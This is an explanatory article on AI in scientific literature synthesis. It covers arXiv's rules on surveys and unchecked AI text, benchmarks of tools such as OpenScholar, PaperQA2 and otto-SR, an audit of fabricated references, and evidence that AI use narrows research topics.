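Many of the surveys repeat each other. More than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, appeared within about a month. In small samples of surveys on similar topics, the share of references in common rose from under 40 per cent before 2022 to over 60 per cent afterwards. This overlap does not prove that AI wrote the surveys, because two good surveys of a topic should cite the same important papers. But if two surveys each cite 100 papers and have 65 in common, someone who has read the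 first will find only 35 new papers in the second.

Lin and colleagues found worse problems in surveys that looked AI-generated. Some copied their categories from earlier surveys or Wikipedia, missed influential papers or cited nonexistent ones. A false claim in a survey can spread further than one in an ordinary paper, because people rely on surveys to learn about work they have not read.

### arXiv's rule for surveys

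On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would accept computer science survey and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). Authors must submit proof of acceptance with the paper. The Decoder reported that arXiv described a "flood" of such papers, many of them AI-generated, which its volunteer moderators were struggling to handle.

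The announcement gave no figures, so Elazar and Antoniak tested the claim in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026). They used a language model to separate surveys and position papers from other computer-science papers, then ran two detectors on titles and abstracts to estimate how many papers in each group were AI-generated. One detector looks for adjectives that language models overuse, and the other is Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used.

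| Estimated share that AI generated | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and position papers, by adjectives | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, by adjectives | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Surveys and position papers, by Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, by Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The adjective method needed a large correction because it flagged 13.1 per cent of surveys from before ChatGPT, when the true figure should have been close to zero. If a detector flags a share *a* of papers, wrongly flags a share *f* of human-written ones and misses no AI-written ones, the true share is (*a* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 13.1 per cent, an uncorrected 38 per cent becomes 29 per cent. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the older papers, but neither method shows whether AI wrote the whole paper or only polished the abstract.

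arXiv was therefore right that surveys are more likely to be AI-generated. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that almost six times as many of these are AI-generated. Even if the rule kept out every AI-generated survey and position paper, it would remove only about one in seven AI-generated papers in computer science. By Pangram's estimate, more than half of the surveys and position papers of 2025 had human-written abstracts, so the rule also holds up many papers that were not part of the problem. And it plainly did not stop the growth of arXiv, where submissions surged in the following year.

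The burden falls unevenly. Surveys and position papers make up 49 per cent of the computers and society category, but 2 per cent of computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak warn that computers and society could lose half its papers. That is an upper limit, because authors can still post a paper once a journal or conference accepts it.

### Delay and junior authors

The strongest practical objection is the delay. A journal may take a year to accept a survey, and Lin and colleagues note that conferences typically do not publish them. If the number of papers on a topic grows by 40 per cent a year, a survey published a year after it was written will miss 29 per cent of the papers that exist when it appears, or half if the number doubles. Medicine can tolerate a gap of eight months more easily because its literature grows much more slowly.

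Authors can publish their surveys elsewhere in the meantime. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, gives posted work a permanent identifier immediately. But it is open only to Stanford authors, and machine-learning researchers are much more likely to look for new work on arXiv.

It is less clear whether the rule hurts junior researchers. A student's survey may be out of date before anyone can cite it, whereas a well-known professor has other ways to reach readers. Reviewers may also favour well-known authors. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites an experiment in which referees saw the same paper under different author names. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of referees when the paper listed only a Nobel laureate, 48 per cent when it was anonymous and 65 per cent when it listed only a junior co-author. A journal could avoid much of this bias by hiding authors' names.

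On the other hand, a flood of unreviewed surveys may hurt unknown authors even more. Kuhle models a reader who can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. Let *ρ* be the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the paper is correct. A correct result is worth *V*, a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking costs *c*. The reader's expected gain is

- 0 from ignoring the paper,
- *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D* from trusting it,
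- *ρV* − *c* from checking it and using it only if it is correct.

Checking is the best choice when the author's reputation, *ρ*, lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*, where *c* is the cost of checking. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, the reader checks authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. If *c* rises to 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. When *c* reaches two-thirds, the range disappears, and the reader trusts everyone with a reputation above two-thirds and ignores everyone below it. In Kuhle's model, the cost of checking rises when papers become easier to write, because more papers compete for the same attention.

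A survey of 200 papers takes a lot of work to check, so readers have good reason to judge it by the author's name. Peer review could give a student's survey a credential that doesn't depend on reputation. But when Kuhle applies the same model to journals, overloaded editors reject unknown authors without review and let famous ones through. The rule therefore helps junior authors only if journals send their surveys to reviewers, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

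Kuhle also objects that the rule brings the biases of peer review into the preprint record, where unpopular views could otherwise appear unfiltered. This matters most for position papers, since authors can still post new experiments that contradict the accepted view.

Lin and colleagues propose replacing many one-off surveys with "live surveys", which resemble medicine's living reviews. An AI agent would add new papers within hours, and experts would correct its summaries, compare methods and decide how to organise the topic. The site would record every change and publish dated, citable versions. This would reduce the delay and the duplication, but experts would have to maintain each topic for years. Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding them with badges, citations and co-authorship of the dated versions. These rewards may not be enough, since *Distill* had a good reputation and still exhausted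 its volunteers.

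## AI tools that search and summarise the literature

AI tools can search millions of papers and write a summary with references in minutes. They have matched specialists at finding a fact buried in a single paper, and the best tools can do much of the routine work of a systematic review. But they find only a small share of the papers an expert would put in a survey, and they are less reliable at judging which claims to accept when papers disagree.

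### How a tool answers a question

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. A literature tool first searches for relevant text, then gives it to the model along with the question. OpenScholar, built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a well-documented example. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe these steps:

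1. **Search.** The tool holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words. A neural network has turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The tool does the same to the question and takes the 100 nearest passages. It adds results from a web search and from a keyword search, which returns the ten most-cited papers for each keyword.
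2. **Rank.** A second, slower network compares the question with each passage and scores its relevance. Citations to the paper raise the score, and no paper may supply more than three passages.
3. **Draft.** A language model receives the best ten passages and writes an answer, marking which passage supports each statement.
4. **Revise.** The model suggests up to three improvements to its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and rewrites.
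5. **Check.** The model looks for statements that need a source and lack one, and adds a citation from the passages.

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues describe PaperQA2, an earlier tool from the non-profit FutureHouse, in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). Its model chooses the next step rather than following a fixed order, and can change the keywords if a search finds little. The tool also follows citations to and from useful papers, as a researcher would.

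Both tools can miss papers in the initial search, because a paper may use a different name for the same idea or be behind a paywall that limits the tool to its abstract. Ranking then removes most of what the search found. Ten passages come to 2,500 words from four to ten papers, so if the answer depends on 60 papers, most of them will never reach the model, even after a second search.

The model can also misinterpret the passages it is given. A passage may report that a method works, while the warning that it works only on small models comes three pages later. The check will probably not detect the error, because the same model compares its answer with the same passages.

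These tools also don't check whether the experiments they summarise were sound. In 2019, a tool summarising papers on metric learning would have repeated the exaggerated gains they reported, even if it had cited every paper accurately.

### Tests of short answers

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on 100 computer-science questions that each took several papers to answer. Experts listed the points a good answer should contain, and covering those points made up 60 per cent of the score. The rest was for general qualities such as length and level of expertise. The table also gives a citation score, which combines how many statements are supported by citations with how many citations support the statements they accompany. The last column comes from a separate test on 108 questions, in which experts compared each tool's answer with one written by a scientist.

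| | Answer score (of 100) | Citation score (of 100) | Experts preferred it to the scientist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | 32% |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | – |
| OpenScholar, own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 70% |

Even the best tools have low citation scores, but the measure is strict and counts a sentence as unsupported if its citation comes in the next sentence. PaperQA2 might also have done better with access to subscription papers, which Asai and colleagues could not give it.

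The tool's 70 per cent win rate is impressive, given that the scientists had spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. But its answers were much longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives an average of 1,447 words for the longer set of AI answers and 424 for the scientists'. To test whether length explained the preference, Asai and colleagues cut 50 of the AI answers to about 330 words. Experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent at full length.

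But the experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to read the cited papers. In a sample of their explanations, 29 per cent mentioned how much an answer covered and 9 per cent mentioned its citations, so they could easily have preferred a broad answer that contained a subtle error.

Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, as the main test of PaperQA2. Each answer appeared in the body of one paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had doctorates or were studying for them tried some of the same questions. They had about a week and were paid for each correct answer.

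| | PaperQA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of the questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |

PaperQA2 and the people answered about the same number of questions correctly. Dividing the second row by the first shows that people answered about 92 per cent of the questions and PaperQA2 only 77 per cent. Its higher precision therefore came from leaving more questions blank, which is desirable in a tool whose answers people may not check.

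The same team used PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopaedia articles about human genes. Experts who did not know whether a statement came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia found that 13.5 per cent of PaperQA2's statements had a citation that failed to support them, compared with 24.9 per cent in Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. Both tools used models from 2024, so newer versions probably do better.

### Tests of survey writing

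Writing a survey requires finding most of the important papers on a topic, which is much harder than finding one fact. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven AI research agents could do this, using 72 well-cited surveys of language-model research in which experts had sorted 3,815 papers into categories. They gave the agents only the topic of each survey and compared the papers the agents found with the experts' selection.

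The best agent, from OpenAI, found 20.9 per cent of the papers in an average survey, or about 11 of 53. Fewer than a third of the papers it listed were in the survey. In a later test with three newer agents, the best found 25.1 per cent, but mainly because the agents listed more papers.

A perfect score would be an unreasonable target, because two experts would not choose the same papers either. In the small samples Lin and colleagues examined, surveys on similar topics shared roughly 40 to 60 per cent of their references. The agents fell well short of that, even though in 119 of 504 runs they found the survey they were supposed to match and could have followed its reference list.

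Zhang and colleagues also asked language models to organise the experts' papers into a hierarchy. The models were good at grouping similar papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match, their groupings scored 36 against the published survey, while two human annotators' groupings scored 23 against each other.

Arranging the groups under broader headings was harder. On a measure of how well each paper's chain of headings matched the survey's, people scored 54 and models 28 on the same ten surveys. A flat list with no organisation scored 27 across all 72 surveys. The gap between people and models was partly because the models used fewer levels than the experts, but people still led by 13 points after a correction for this.

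The citations in an AI-written survey also need checking. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports that when the stage that follows an outline and checks citations was removed from its system, only 61 per cent of the references could be matched to real papers. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, argues that earlier tests measure surface quality and miss a survey's academic value.

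*SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes another system that writes surveys and reports a manual check of its output. The most common faults were thin discussion of open problems and weak comparison between papers, while summaries of single studies were more reliable. The paper recommends human help with choosing papers and checking evidence, because errors at those stages are hard to correct during writing.

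### Screening and extracting data for systematic reviews

AI is better suited to systematic reviews, because reviewers set the rules in advance and much of the work is applying them thousands of times. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a system, otto-SR, on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system had higher sensitivity than human researchers (96.7 against 81.7 per cent) and nearly the same specificity. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) collected earlier results and found that the performance of other systems varies widely. The next table applies four of these measurements to an imaginary search that returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible.

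| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Eligible studies kept | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 97 | 208 |
| Human researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% | 82 | 188 |
| GPT-4 in one review | 80.6% | 99.6% | 81 | 40 |
| A language model in another study | 97.1% | 37.7% | 97 | 6,168 |

Of the last two systems, GPT-4 leaves people little to read but misses a fifth of the relevant records, while the other model finds nearly all of them but leaves people with over 6,000 irrelevant ones. A high sensitivity therefore means little unless the specificity is also known. The choice of model also affects sensitivity, which ranged from 77 to 100 per cent when *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on titles and abstracts from five reviews.

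otto-SR also extracted data more accurately than the human researchers, with 93.1 per cent of 4,495 data points correct compared with their 79.7. Its developers then used it to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. After two people had checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

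Accuracy depends on what a tool has to extract. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) had language models repeat a human data extraction from 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. The quality depended strongly on how structured and subjective each item was, and items such as a disease model's assumptions and limitations needed more interpretation. Some apparent errors may have been mistakes in the human data used to check the results.

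Most of the evidence on these tools comes from the people who built them. Knowledgespeak reports that Cochrane considers this a weakness of many existing evaluations and has begun its own. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Cochrane will test tools on real reviews as teams write them. Slides from the National Academies suggest demanding thresholds for such tests of 95 per cent sensitivity for screening and 98 per cent for data extraction. otto-SR would meet the first threshold and probably miss the second, but the human researchers it was compared with would miss both by a much wider margin.

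### Judging conflicting evidence

Reviewers also have to decide how far to trust each study. They use checklists to rate its risk of bias, asking for example whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between otto-SR's ratings and the reference ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the checklist.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, describe the results of early studies as mixed. They also note that experts rate bias inconsistently, so agreement with experts is an imperfect standard for judging the models.

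Readers who have rated each study must still decide what to believe when two good ones disagree. As a first step towards resolving such disagreements, Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to search for contradictions. It extracted 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers and flagged 6.85 per cent of them as contradicted by other papers.

That number needs checking because, in an earlier test with known answers, the tool wrongly reported a contradiction for 7 per cent of true statements. At that error rate, it would have flagged about 220 claims even if no paper contradicted any of them.

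When experts saw the tool's evidence and reasoning for 100 of the flagged claims, they agreed with 70 per cent, so many of the contradictions were probably real, although the tool's reasoning may have swayed the experts. In another test, five experts received the same passages as the tool without its conclusions. They agreed with the tool on 60 per cent of claims and with each other on 75.5 per cent. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50 per cent agreement. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the tool was overconfident.

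Identifying a contradiction correctly does not explain it. One flagged claim placed a protein in a single part of the cell, but later work found it elsewhere too. A reader needs to know whether the newer methods were better or the cells were different, and none of these tests measured whether a tool can work that out. Metric learning would make a good test. Evaluators could give a tool only the papers published before 2020 and ask it whether the field's newer methods were really better.

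### Invented references

Language models can cite papers that do not exist. In Asai and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama invented 78 to 98 per cent of the papers they cited when they had no search tool. OpenScholar's own model invented none, because it cites passages that its search has found.

Invented references have reached the published literature. For a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection for fabricated references. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces part of the letter and gives the share of papers that had at least one.

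| Period | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a twelvefold increase in the number of fabricated references per paper published. The share of papers affected rose tenfold. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that review articles had the highest rate.

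The true numbers could be higher. About 9 per cent of the references the system flagged were probably genuine, but Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references it missed. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 28.5 million of the 125.6 million. Many invented references may be among those left out, because a paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own.

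The audit could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology lists careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) as possible explanations. The timing points to AI, since the rate rose most sharply from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

The audit detected no fabricated references in 276 of every 277 papers. Real references that do not support the claims they follow may be a more common problem. Hosseini, commenting on the audit for Retraction Watch, called inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations the bigger problem (reproduced in Library Journal infoDOCKET, 2026). Software can check whether a paper exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. Literature tools search before generating text, which prevents invented references but not unsupported claims.

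### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper containing "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. The statement came from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

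Authors may still use AI. CERN Courier (2026) gives citations to nonexistent papers and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers as examples of what could lead to a suspension. Dietterich reasons that if authors missed something so obvious, readers cannot trust the rest of the paper.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubt is reasonable if moderators have to find the evidence themselves. At 35 references per paper, September's submissions would have contained about 1.4 million, and a moderator who spends 30 seconds on a paper cannot look up its full reference list.

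Software could do most of that work, as it did for the 97 million references in the *Lancet* audit. If arXiv papers contained fabricated references as often as biomedical papers did in early 2026, there would have been about 146 cases in September. That is few enough for people to confirm each one, which they would have to do because about one flag in eleven could be wrong and a ban is a serious penalty.

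The rule will be much harder to apply to anything that software cannot look up. Dietterich's statement also holds authors responsible for AI-generated errors and misleading content, which only a specialist may notice. An author can also use a reference checker to remove invented references before submitting, without having read the remaining papers.

### More capacity or more of the same

Proponents hope these tools will let synthesis keep up with publication. *Automating the practice of science* argues that a person can combine perhaps a few hundred articles in a review, while language models might manage thousands or millions, including articles in languages the reviewer cannot read. OpenScholar with GPT-4o answered a question for about 5 cents, compared with nearly an hour of a scientist's time. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents OpenScholar as a way for scientists to stay current.

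The tests support this view for narrow tasks. A team that had to screen 11,000 new publications to update a review could leave most of the screening to a system as good as otto-SR. But OpenScholar's developers think such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

Faster reading speeds up synthesis only where reading is what slows it down. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth compares the push for AI in science to widening a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* estimates that screening takes 30 to 40 per cent of the time spent on a systematic review. Even if screening took no time, a review that now takes 67 weeks would still take 40 to 47. In machine learning, the slow part is often rerunning experiments under equal conditions,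 which summarising papers faster does not speed up.

The same models also help people write more papers and surveys, so the literature grows along with the capacity to search it. If a tool halves the time needed to read a field but the field doubles in size, reading it takes as long as before.

Literature tools might also send everyone to the same papers. OpenScholar's keyword search and its ranking both favour the most-cited papers. Its search for similar passages ignores citations and can find a good paper that nobody has cited, but that paper then has to compete with highly cited ones for ten places. Google Scholar also favours cited papers, but its users can scroll down to see more results.

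Suppose 1,000 researchers ask about a topic with 500 relevant papers. If each read ten at random, every paper would have about 20 readers, but if a tool gave them all the same ten, the other 490 would have none. Some shared reading could counteract fragmentation. But a good paper outside the ten might never get its first citation, and so never become easier to find. This risk follows from how the tools rank papers, and the evaluations did not measure what users went on to read or cite.

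### AI use and the range of research topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues found signs of narrowing in research that uses AI, but they did not study literature tools (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding computer science, and used a language model to identify 310,957 that applied AI methods, for example to classify images or predict protein structures. Most of these methods are older than ChatGPT.

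Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The difference remained among scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists could be more likely to adopt AI, which might partly explain it.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of papers with positions *p*ᵢ and an average position *c*, the range is the distance from the average to the farthest paper:

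max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖.

The typical range was 4.63 per cent smaller for samples of AI papers than for samples of other papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

The measurement compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, although the study's abstract describes the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, too few to have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63 per cent. Papers that use the same family of methods also share vocabulary in their abstracts, which would bring them closer together on this measure even if their subjects were just as varied. A comparison with papers that share some other method, such as a type of microscope, would show how much of the difference is specific to AI.

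Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper did. They take this as a sign that researchers gather around a popular result without engaging with one another. But the papers citing an AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics, which may have given researchers less reason to cite each other. Citations were also more unequal among AI papers (Gini coefficient 0.754) than among non-AI papers (0.690).

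Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The explanation that best fits their data is that scientists apply AI where data are plentiful, which draws effort towards well-studied subjects. That would affect which problems scientists work on, but it gives little indication of whether a literature tool would narrow what they read.
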